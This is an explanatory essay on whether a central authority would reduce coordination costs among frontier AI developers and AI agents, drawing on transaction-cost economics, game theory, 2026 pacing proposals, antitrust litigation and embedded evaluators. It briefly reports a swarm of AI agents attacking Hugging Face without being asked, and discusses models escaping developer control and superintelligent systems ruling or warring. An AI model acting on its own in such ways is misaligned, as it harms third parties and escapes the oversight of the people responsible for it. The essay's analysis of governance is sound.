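# Does central authority lower coordination costs among competing AI developers and agents?

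## What is being compared, and how to count the costs

Coordination costs are what independent actors spend or lose because each decides for itself. Part of the effort goes into making and enforcing deals, which means finding the other side, haggling, checking that it keeps its word, and punishing it if it doesn't. The rest goes into protection against actors with whom there is no deal, or none that anybody trusts. A central authority, meaning one body that can set rules for all the actors concerned and compel them to comply, might reduce both. But running it also takes resources, and it can use its power against those it governs.

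Two groups in artificial intelligence can coordinate either voluntarily or under a central authority. The first is a handful of rival frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. In 2026, some of their leaders publicly argued for pacing, which means limiting the speed of capability development to what safety work can keep up with. The second is thousands of AI agents, systems that take many steps towards a goal, often alongside other agents. In voluntary coordination, any member may refuse or leave, and only interest, reputation or reciprocity sustains the agreement. For agents, a central authority would usually be an orchestrator, a program or model that assigns the work and checks the results.

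### What deals cost

The idea that people set up organisations partly to reduce the cost of making deals comes from the economist Ronald Coase. Prices are supposed to steer resources to where they are worth most, but inside a company a worker changes department because a manager tells him to. In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asked why companies exist if prices can do this job. He answered that using the market is costly, because somebody has to find out the prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. A company replaces those contracts with one, in which the worker agrees, for a wage, to follow directions within certain limits.

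Economists now call these transaction costs. In *The Firm, the Market, and the Law*, Coase (1988) adopted a colleague's division of them into search and information, bargaining and decision, and policing and enforcement costs. It helps to separate policing from enforcement, because monitoring and punishing require different powers.

| Cost | Among frontier developers | Among AI agents |
|---|---|---|
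| Search | Finding out who is close enough to the frontier that a pact needs them | Finding an agent that can do a subtask, and learning whose it is |
| Bargaining | Settling what counts as a dangerous training run | Settling who gets the computing time, or whose version of a file stands |
| Monitoring | Inspecting data centres and test results | Checking that another agent did what it reported |
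| Enforcement | Fines, lawsuits, loss of chips | Withholding payment, cutting off access |

Even if command saves on the cost of making deals, Coase thought it works less well as a firm grows. Each extra transaction costs more to organise, and the person in charge makes more mistakes in allocating resources, especially when the firm's activities are unlike each other or far apart. So a firm should grow only until one more transaction costs as much inside it as on the open market, which is why one big firm doesn't produce everything. A firm that organises things badly loses out because the people it deals with can go back to the open market. An authority over every developer would not face this check, because the developers would have no open market to go back to.

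If five developers each settle terms with every other, they need 10 deals, while a thousand agents need 499,500 (n(n−1)/2). If each deals only with a centre, they need five and a thousand. This makes the case for a centre look much stronger for agents than for companies. But a deal between two programs may cost almost nothing, and a common standard also needs only one signature per member, without a central authority. Coase gives commodity exchanges as an example. The traders own the exchange, write its very detailed rules, settle disputes and punish offenders. Coase thinks this works because they meet in one place, deal in a narrow range of goods, and value the right to trade there so highly that exclusion is a serious threat. Frontier developers are few enough to meet in one room, but it is less clear that they share anything valuable enough to make exclusion a serious threat.

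Williamson (2009), in his Nobel lecture *Transaction Cost Economics*, makes a point that proposals to centralise often overlook. Every arrangement has transaction costs, so they bear on a choice only where they differ between the options. For example, an inspector with legal powers still has to look inside the same data centres as a voluntary inspector, and saves only the cost of arguing about access or of several rivals each doing the checking. Central authority should save most on bargaining, because no contract foresees everything and large shocks push the parties to renegotiate. Williamson's theory predicts that hierarchy works better than contract when such shocks hit partners who have sunk money into their relationship and can't easily switch. He cites more than 800 empirical tests of the theory by 2006, with broadly favourable results. However, the theory mainly addresses whether a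 company makes a part or buys it, so applying it to the governance of rival AI companies is a long extrapolation.

### What mistrust costs

Security costs are what actors spend or lose guarding against each other through arming, secrecy, racing and open conflict. A developer might incur them by releasing a model early because a competitor is about to release one, or by keeping a safety finding private because publishing it would reveal a method. Agents incur them when they re-verify every message in case another agent is hostile.

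These costs can be high even when nobody wants a fight. The standard account of why is *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), by the political scientist Robert Jervis, which showed that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe, so they respond in kind. One of his examples is a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the Persian–Afghan border. If only Britain built, it gained; if only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off; if both built, each would have spent a good deal of money for no advantage. The memorandum recommended building but, as Jervis points out, left out the case in which neither side built.

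Had the two governments left the border alone, both would have enjoyed the result, whoever did more to bring it about. That makes it a public good, something that benefits everyone in a group whether or not they helped to pay for it. A slower and safer pace of AI development would be another, and so would published safety research. Public goods tempt people to let others pay, and Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, summarises the usual finding about group size: as members multiply, each one's restraint brings it less while the temptation to cheat stays where it was. (Hegemonic stability theory, from international relations, proposes that one dominant actor may gain enough to pay for the good itself.)

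### Two games in which an authority does different work

Whether overcoming mistrust takes force or only information depends on what the actors want. Game theorists use two small models to study this question. In both, developers A and B each choose to hold back or to race. Results are ranked from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), and the first number in each cell is developer A's. The rankings follow Jervis.

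The first is the prisoner's dilemma:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A gets one more point by racing, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So if they play once, both race and get 2 points each, though they could have had 3 each if neither had raced. Knowing this doesn't help them, and neither does promising not to race, because each does better by breaking the promise.

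An authority could change these payoffs by imposing a penalty f on anyone who races. If the rival holds back, racing then yields 4 − f and holding back yields 3. If the rival races, racing yields 2 − f and holding back yields 1. Any certain penalty above 1 therefore makes holding back the better choice whatever the rival does. If the authority catches only half of those who race, the penalty must be above 2, so weaker monitoring requires harsher penalties. Jervis notes that each player would willingly give up its own power to defect if the others lost theirs too. This is the best argument for compulsion, and it doesn't assume that anyone is wicked or stupid.

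The second is the assurance game, which Jervis calls the stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together or slip off after a rabbit alone:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here mutual restraint is everyone's first choice, and A races only out of fear that B will. If A puts the chance of B holding back at q, its expected payoff is 1 + 3q from holding back and 2 + q from racing, so A holds back whenever q is above one half. An authority could secure mutual restraint by punishing racing, but a trusted report of what B is doing would be enough. Insurance that raised the payoff for holding back alone from 1 to 1.5 would also help, by lowering the threshold for q to one third. Neither table reflects Jervis's point that leaders can't bind their successors, so a report about a rival's intentions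 that is true today may be of little use in two years.

Dasdan says AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. In a preliminary working paper, written with AI assistance, he lists five conditions for what he calls a structural tragedy: several independent actors, a two-way choice that harms others, an advantage to defecting whatever the rest do, a shared loss when all defect, and serious obstacles to enforcement. He finds all five in AI development. His argument depends most on the third condition, which is a claim about preferences. A company that would rather share a slow pace than win a dangerous race doesn't satisfy it, and for that company the second table is the right one. Wagner argued earlier, in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, that both games are usually inadequate models of that problem. They are probably most useful for asking what a proposed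 authority would be for, because a body that only needs to reassure people can do without most of the powers that a body built to punish must have.

### Who can refuse, and who can leave

People use "centralisation" for arrangements that have little in common. We can classify most of them by whether members can refuse a rule and whether they can leave.

| Arrangement | Can a member refuse? | Can it leave? |
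|---|---|---|
| Voluntary coordination | Yes | Yes |
| Hegemon: an actor so much stronger than the rest that it can set and uphold the rules among formally independent actors | On paper; the hegemon can make refusal expensive | On paper, at a similar price |
| Regulator: a public body with legal powers over one activity | No, though it can sue, lobby or vote | By moving abroad or giving up the activity |
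| Imperial order: rule by one power over others who have lost the right to decide for themselves | No | Only by successful revolt |
| Singleton: a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level | No | No, since nothing lies outside |

A national regulator is a central authority for companies in its territory but not for rivals abroad, so it can belong in two rows at once. An orchestrator resembles Coase's employer. The agents under it take orders, and their owners can usually withdraw them. The hegemon's row does not show a danger that Jervis saw. A state that nobody can hurt may be relaxed and generous, but it can also safely exploit others, and they will arm if they expect it to.

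The last row comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as an order whose top agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and effectively control major features of its domain, including taxation. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful machine would qualify, and so would a moral code that everyone follows because following it benefits them. The moral code hardly belongs in this row, since nobody gives orders. Bostrom treats the ability to solve global coordination problems as something all singletons share, so citing the concept as evidence that one ruler coordinates well would be circular.

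### The account

For any of these arrangements the total cost has four parts:

**total cost = transaction costs + security costs + cost of running the authority + expected losses from its abuse**

The third term includes the authority's salaries and offices, the cost of setting it up, and the damage from its honest mistakes. The fourth is the probability of abuse, p, times the loss if it happens, L. Voluntary arrangements have these terms too, though they are normally small. A pact needs a secretariat, and companies that can agree to slow down can also agree to raise prices. A low first term isn't always better, because rivals who never negotiate have no transaction costs but a larger second term.

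Centralising is worth it only if the first two terms fall by more than the last two rise. Some invented figures show how little a large saving settles:

| | Voluntary | Central |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction costs | 30 | 10 |
| Security costs | 50 | 15 |
| Running cost | 2 | 20 |
| Expected abuse | 3 | 1,000 × p |
| **Total** | **85** | **45 + 1,000 × p** |

The authority cuts coordination costs from 80 to 25. If the chance of abuse is 2%, the central arrangement costs 65 in total, much less than the alternative. At 5% it costs 95, which is more than the alternative. The break-even point is 4%, and it's hard to see how anyone could estimate such a probability precisely enough to tell 2% from 5%. When the possible loss is very large, the fourth term can far outweigh the other three.

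A central authority's promise to intervene only where that brings a net gain doesn't guarantee that it will do at least as well as voluntary coordination. A defender of centralisation can argue that it does, and that the authority will sometimes do better, because it would otherwise leave everyone alone. Williamson considered the same argument about companies, where it seems to prove that one enormous firm should own everything. He said the argument fails because it relies on promises that are not self-enforcing. The owner promises to intervene only when that helps and to share the gains honestly, but the owner also keeps the accounts and decides what counts as helping. An AI authority that promised to act only against dangerous training runs would also decide which runs were dangerous, unless somebody else could overrule it.

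Williamson wanted analysts to judge public and private arrangements by the same standard, flaws included, and to count the cost of switching from one to the other. If nobody can describe a feasible alternative that still comes out ahead, he would presume that the existing arrangement is efficient, unless the obstacles to changing it are themselves unfair. By this standard, the messy record of voluntary pacts should be compared with the regulator a legislature would really create, not an ideal one. Comparing an imagined pact among reasonable people with the worst government in history is just as one-sided.

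Bostrom considered most of this balance two decades ago. He thought a singleton could avoid arms races, which are costly even when no war follows. He also wrote that some kinds of singleton would add substantial bureaucracy, and that whether this outweighed the gains from coordination depended on the singleton's structure and technology and on the severity of the problems only it could solve. He worried more about the fourth term. When one state among many goes bad, its people can emigrate, its rivals can overtake it or invade, and better-run neighbours show that alternatives are possible. None of these checks exists under a bad singleton, which is a reason to expect L to grow as one moves down the table of arrangements, even if p stays the same.

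The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider the same trade-off with AI systems as the actors. Suppose each new superintelligent system has a 10% chance of sharing human values. If one such system is in charge, humanity has a 10% chance of a good ruler. If there are many, roughly a tenth will be on humanity's side, and people may still have allies to bargain with. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively judge that many systems are safer than one, so they accept higher security costs to avoid a 90% chance of a disastrous ruler. They concede that frequent enough conflict among the systems would reverse this conclusion, since humans could die as bystanders in a long war. This reasoning also assumes that the systems turn out well or badly independently of one another. If developers train them by similar methods, they may share the same flaw, and a large population would then offer much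 less protection.

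## What voluntary agreement has cost AI developers in 2026

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if its safeguards fell behind, whatever its competitors did. It dropped the promise in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it must add as its models grow more capable. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A lead works like the insurance in the assurance game, since a developer that is far ahead loses little by holding back alone. Without one, Anthropic no longer wanted to risk the worst result in either table.

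A developer in either game might drop such a pledge, so the revision doesn't show which table describes Anthropic. People at several frontier developers later presented themselves as players of the assurance game. In July, employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter that described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, 2026).

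### Three steps and their backers

Anthropic's chief executive took up the letter's theme on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei argued for pacing and gave two reasons. AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their own successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though nobody had asked them to. He didn't want training to stop. He thought that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent the time on safety. His plan had three steps:

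1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for other developers. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should pace the frontier and promised evaluators the same kind of access. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, as Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Outlook India's *Anthropic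 CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. That would be a very different agreement, because the feedback loop that worries Amodei runs inside the laboratories and would not slow if companies withheld their products.

Before bargaining over terms, developers have to work out who needs to sign. Alberto thinks that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate the frontier, in which case two signatures might be enough for now. Amodei would start with the democracies and restrict China's access to advanced chips in the meantime. China would be hard to recruit to such a pact because the pact is partly meant to keep it behind. Tom's Hardware reports that China Daily, a state newspaper, objected to the proposal, describing it as a club that drafts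 its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

### Why a promise to slow down may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade, and courts apply it to restraints they consider unreasonable. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, they use two tests. Price fixing, bid rigging and bare agreements among competitors to restrict output are illegal per se, so courts don't consider their effects. For other agreements, courts follow the rule of reason and weigh the benefits to competition against the harm.

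A pacing agreement could count as an output restriction, because its members promise to limit the quantity, quality or pace of what they produce. The legal test a court applied would probably decide the case. If the court treated the agreement as a naked restriction on output, Holland & Knight doubt that any safety justification would save it. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), where a professional body argued that competitive bidding would lead to cheap and dangerous engineering. The Court held that the Sherman Act doesn't allow competitors to defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

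An agreement's legal risk and usefulness depend heavily on its wording. Holland & Knight contrast a promise to slow capability development collectively with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The second is much safer in court, but it doesn't oblige anyone to slow down. Amodei suggested limits on the computing power used for training, on the structure of training runs, and on the use of AI to improve AI. Such limits would be far more useful than general expressions of support, but they would also be much easier to challenge in court.

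Six days after the essay, on 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed the first lawsuit, *Buist v. Anthropic*, in a federal court in California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. As Stan (2026) describes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, they allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and they want an injunction and triple damages. They rely on public statements and press reports, and have no leaked documents or confidential witnesses. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need an antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for an exemption, and the day after that its policy chief confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the companies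 knew the risk because a waiver had been requested, and that their decision to go ahead proves intent.

The plaintiffs accept that development should slow, but they want each company to answer for its own products. In CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* (2026), they argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", which is close to what the Court told the engineers.

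The weak point in the plaintiffs' case is whether there was an agreement at all. "Dario is right" commits Musk to nothing, and letting evaluators in doesn't by itself make a chatbot worse. The weeks of talks are harder for the defendants to explain. The plaintiffs also date the coordination to the July letter, but if employees signed it for themselves, it's poor evidence of what their employers agreed. No court had tested the allegations when the press reported them in September. Even if the companies win, they will have paid lawyers to defend them over an agreement they may never have made, and they have a reason to keep their next statement vague.

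An authority discourages racing by penalising it, but antitrust law can penalise developers for agreeing to hold back. The payoff tables show how this can spoil a deal. Suppose lawsuits are expected to cost each member of a pact g points. In the prisoner's dilemma, a pact that everyone keeps then yields 3 − g each, so if g is above 1, both developers would have been better off racing for 2 points each. In the assurance game, the pact yields 4 − g each, so if g is above 1, a developer does better to race even when it is certain that its rival will hold back. Section 1 doesn't apply to a company that slows down by its own decision, so the legal risk comes from developers assuring each other that they will hold back.

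### The search for an exemption

Existing law protects parts of what the developers want to do. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason, and ventures that register are spared triple damages. Holland & Knight consider this only partial protection. The act covers companies that do research together, whereas a pacing pact would have each company promise to do less research on its own.

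Sharing warnings is easier. In 2014 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyber threats were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* treats this as a useful model for safety work, though it doesn't settle whether competitors may coordinate their pace, capabilities or release dates. A company can also ask the Department of Justice to review a planned collaboration in advance, and the department was reportedly considering new guidance. But even if the department decides not to sue, subscribers still can. Developers would probably need an act of Congress to eliminate the claim in *Buist*.

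Amodei wanted the government to mediate the talks, or at least to permit them through a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted by CBS News). But by October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). Some senators had already tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

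The administration was unenthusiastic. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that incumbents would use it to keep competitors out. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law left enough room for safety work and offered to meet any laboratory with a concrete concern. Mondaq also quotes two officials from the previous administration who saw no need for an exemption. One of them, Jonathan Kanter, said that companies "do not need to coordinate in order to deliver safe and secure products". President Trump called the idea that AI would take over the world a hoax. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* (2026) reports that Republican senator Josh Hawley answered the request with "no, no, no", although he wants AI companies held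 liable for reckless design.

By mid-November, two months of lobbying had not settled whether developers could discuss a coordinated slowdown with each other. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors whether such a slowdown counts as ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection.

Kanter's remark holds for a defect that harms a company's own customers, who can sue or leave. It is less convincing for a race in which a company that slows down on its own falls behind, and Anthropic's February revision is an example of a promise weakened by that pressure. Hawley's plan at least addresses the incentive, because it would make recklessness expensive without requiring competitors to agree. It would do less about harms too large for the responsible company to pay for.

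### What evaluators see, and who pays them

Members of a pact also need a reason to trust each other. Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to this and compares them to the supervisors who sit alongside the staff of large banks. They would check whether a company follows the training and safety practices it claims to, report incidents, and help assess during training whether models behave as intended.

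Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access, starting in October, for a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026). They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can demand narrow redactions, but METR can publicly object to them without revealing the redacted material.

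Anthropic is developing three levels of access for evaluators, and most evaluators will get less than METR's employee-like access. At the lowest level, an evaluator investigates a narrow question and needs permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report at this level. At the middle level, an evaluator gets more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR has similar publication rights.

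Secrecy made these terms hard to negotiate, because the details an evaluator needs to judge a risk may also be ones a company regards as valuable intellectual property. Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, CNA reports, although Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concludes that the companies are doing something good but haven't delivered the full access they promised, because they have secrets to protect. The security specialist Jacob Krell also objects to the number of reviewers, saying in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* (2026) that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, and he expects METR's staff to spend most of their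 time keeping up.

Pacing would be easier if each developer knew how much computing power the others were using, but rivals can't safely share those figures directly. Anthropic lists compute and training information among the things it can't publish. An evaluator could read the figures and report only whether they were within a limit, which would also reduce the antitrust risk of competitors exchanging sensitive data. Evaluators were in place before any pacing agreement, however, and the September endorsements contained no limit for them to check against.

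Who pays depends on the evaluator. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and shouldn't depend on it financially or operationally. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, according to *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, a hostile opinion article in The American Conservative. The article still questions METR's independence, because some of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. It also claims that Anthropic is paying Accenture, a consulting firm it has engaged as an evaluator, $1 billion over five years, but that figure needs confirmation.

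Both ways of paying have problems. Donor funding spares developers the expense of monitoring, but it limits the number of inspectors to what donors will fund. If developers pay, they also choose the evaluators, who may soften their criticism in the hope of another contract. A public authority wouldn't necessarily fix this. A bill that Anthropic drafted for Congress would place evaluators under the Commerce Department, but the laboratories might pay their salaries, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*.

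### The White House accord

The most formal agreement of the year came on 29 September, when Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each signatory agreed to four things:

- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and that keep the models from hacking into systems
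- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes any problems

The signatories also agreed to meet to establish standards and best practices. The wording in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) adds that it may later make sense to turn these steps into law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories named no common auditor or single testing method. Each company can therefore pass its own auditor's test, and the results may not be comparable.

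On 3 December officials met the six companies to set dates, as CNA reported from a White House statement:

| Commitment | Date |
|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | 31 December 2026 |
| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance (an aim) | 31 January 2027 |

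These dates make it easier to notice a company that does nothing. But the four commitments don't require anyone to slow down, and a company that breaks them has broken no law, though it might be embarrassed or give Congress a reason to legislate. Enforcement takes little effort because the signatories agreed to very little that anyone could enforce. The accord does include Meta, which did not endorse pacing in September, so asking for less may have attracted more companies.

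Amodei doesn't think voluntary coordination is enough. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wrote in September that regulation would work best because it reaches companies unwilling to cooperate, and he defended voluntary standards as something to do while legislators catch up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own development completely, and pacing.

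Anthropic's draft bill, which it described as the proposals it had advocated since June, is much narrower. According to Truthout, the government could block a model only over an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to at least 50 people. The risk would have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could bring a case, and only federal judges in Washington could order a halt. Those limits would make abuse harder, but the bill wouldn't let the government set the pace of AI development.

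### The cartel objection

The American Conservative argues that a pact and regulation would mainly benefit the companies proposing them. Frontier developers spend enormous sums keeping up with each other, and OpenAI's losses grew in the second quarter of 2026 despite record revenue. A pact would let them cut that spending without fear that a more ambitious competitor would overtake them. Regulation would then burden new companies that can't afford lawyers and audits. Open models, including cheap Chinese ones, might suffer most. The magazine points out that Hugging Face used an open model to analyse the July attack because Claude's safeguards got in the way.

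Its best historical example is the American railway cartels, which were hard to hold together because members secretly gave customers rebates. The railway companies lobbied for a rule requiring every railway to publish its rates, which made cheating visible. Embedded evaluators could make cheating visible among AI developers too. Verifying a safety pact also helps a cartel, because both depend on catching members who compete harder than they promised.

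But less self-serving motives would produce much of the same behaviour. Any end to an arms race saves the participants money, so the savings don't show that money was the purpose. A limit on the most capable models also holds back the leaders first, and gives followers time to catch up unless the rules bind them too. Amodei's November proposals fit poorly with the simple version of the charge. thezvi quotes him as saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that complying with AI legislation shouldn't protect a company from liability. A company seeking only to protect itself would probably ask for the opposite on both points.

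None of this disproves the objection. An industry can want safety and still write rules that suit its members, and customers can't tell whether a model was delayed for more testing or because it was expensive to run. The objection is strongest against a broad exemption that would let developers set their own limits in private. It is weaker against evaluators who publish their findings, since a company can give them access without making any agreement with a rival. Its strength against a public rule is somewhere in between, depending on who writes the rule and whether smaller developers can afford to comply.

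### What an authority would do to these costs

Suppose that the United States had an agency with legal power to limit training runs and inspect the companies. Its effect on the costs of 2026 would be roughly this:

| Cost | Effect of a national authority |
|---|---|
| Antitrust risk of an agreed limit | Removed, if the limit is a legal order |
| Persuading American holdouts to join | Removed |
| Negotiating evaluators' access company by company | Largely removed |
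| Deciding what counts as too fast | Moved to the authority |
| Hiring inspectors and punishing violations | Moved to the authority |
| Understanding what happens inside a laboratory | Left |
| Protecting trade secrets from those who inspect | Left |
| Dealing with developers abroad | Left |

Only part of the apparently large saving in the first row counts in favour of central authority. Companies that obey an order aren't conspiring with each other, and the plaintiffs in *Buist* stress that no agency had compelled the conduct. But existing law makes voluntary coordination cost more than it has to. Congress could remove this cost with a narrow exemption for supervised safety agreements and leave the developers free to refuse or withdraw.

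Holdouts are a better argument for compulsion. No exemption would make Musk slow his research if he doesn't want to, but a regulator with a large enough penalty might. The regulator would then have to decide how much computing power is too much, which the developers have so far avoided doing, and revise the limit as methods change. Incumbents would have every reason to influence its decisions, so the bargaining and the cartel problem would continue inside the agency.

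The costs in the last three rows don't depend much on who is in charge. A federal inspector could demand to see the model architecture, which METR can't do, but would face the same volume of internal documents, and a leak would do more damage. A Chinese developer could ignore an American agency as freely as it can ignore Amodei.

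## When rivals hold back without being made to

An authority has to force developers to slow down only if they wouldn't do so voluntarily. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh quote both remarks and take them to mean each firm would slow down if its rivals did.

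This kind of restraint depends on firms reacting to each other, which some early models of AI races left out. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), each developer decides once how much safety to give up for speed, so none can respond to a rival's choice. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms change speed at any moment.

### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

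Each firm picks a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). Its capability is the total of its past speeds, so a firm that pauses keeps what it has already built. A safety threshold, representing progress in alignment research or institutional preparedness, rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms' capabilities are at or below the threshold. Once the leading firm crosses it, both firms face a hazard λ, the rate at which a disaster may strike and permanently end their profits. Pausing above the threshold doesn't remove the hazard, because the existing models stay dangerous until safety work catches up.

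Before any disaster, a firm with capability A, facing a rival with capability B, earns profit at the rate

**exp(αA − βB)**

Each firm's progress raises its own profit at rate α and lowers its rival's at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when both advance equally. They discount future profits at rate r, and development costs them nothing. Both care only about profit, so any restraint in this model is self-interested.

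In this model, pacing means that both firms move along the threshold at speed g. A racing firm gains an extra 1 − g of capability per unit of time. If both race, each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β), because each benefits from its own progress and suffers from the other's. If only one races, its profit grows faster by (1 − g)α. Either way, racing exposes both firms to the hazard.

Fudenberg and Koh show that the firms' behaviour depends on where the effective hazard falls relative to these two growth rates. The effective hazard is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the actual hazard, which may rise. The table shows which behaviour can be an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by departing from it alone.

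| Effective hazard | Possible equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

When the hazard is low, a firm that races gets at least as much as it would if both raced, whatever its rival does, and that is more than it would get from pacing. When the hazard is high, a firm in the lead would rather slow down for a while even if its rival kept racing. Between the two cutoffs, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Both firms would prefer that both pace, but neither can bring that about just by slowing down.

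### A worked example

Suppose α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, with a constant hazard above the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh use these four values for one of their figures, but there the hazard grows with distance from the threshold. The results below are therefore simple arithmetic from their formulas, not results they report.

The cutoffs are 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and 0.5 × 2 = 1.0. Pacing forever is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) = 1/2.5 = 0.400, in multiples of a firm's current profit rate. Racing together forever is worth 1/(r − α + β + λ), or 1/(2 + λ). The last two columns show what a firm would get if its rival never reacted.

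| Hazard | Both pace | Both race | Race against a rival that always paces | Pace against a rival that always races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.417 | 0.526 | 0.294 |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.417 | 0.256 |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | 0.370 | 0.238 |

At a hazard of 0.9, these are the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. A firm gets 0.417 if it races while its rival paces, and 0.400 if both pace. But a rival that can see the firm racing will react. If it starts racing immediately, the first firm gets only 0.345, so pacing is better. Both firms can therefore keep pacing without outside punishment if each paces until the other races, and then races forever. Racing is also an equilibrium, because a firm that expects its rival to race regardless gets 0.345 by racing and only 0.256 by pacing.

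At a hazard of 0.4, no threat can sustain pacing, because joint racing is worth more to the firms than joint pacing. If they race forever, disaster is certain and arrives after 2.5 time units on average. They race anyway because they discount future profits so heavily that losing them that late hardly matters.

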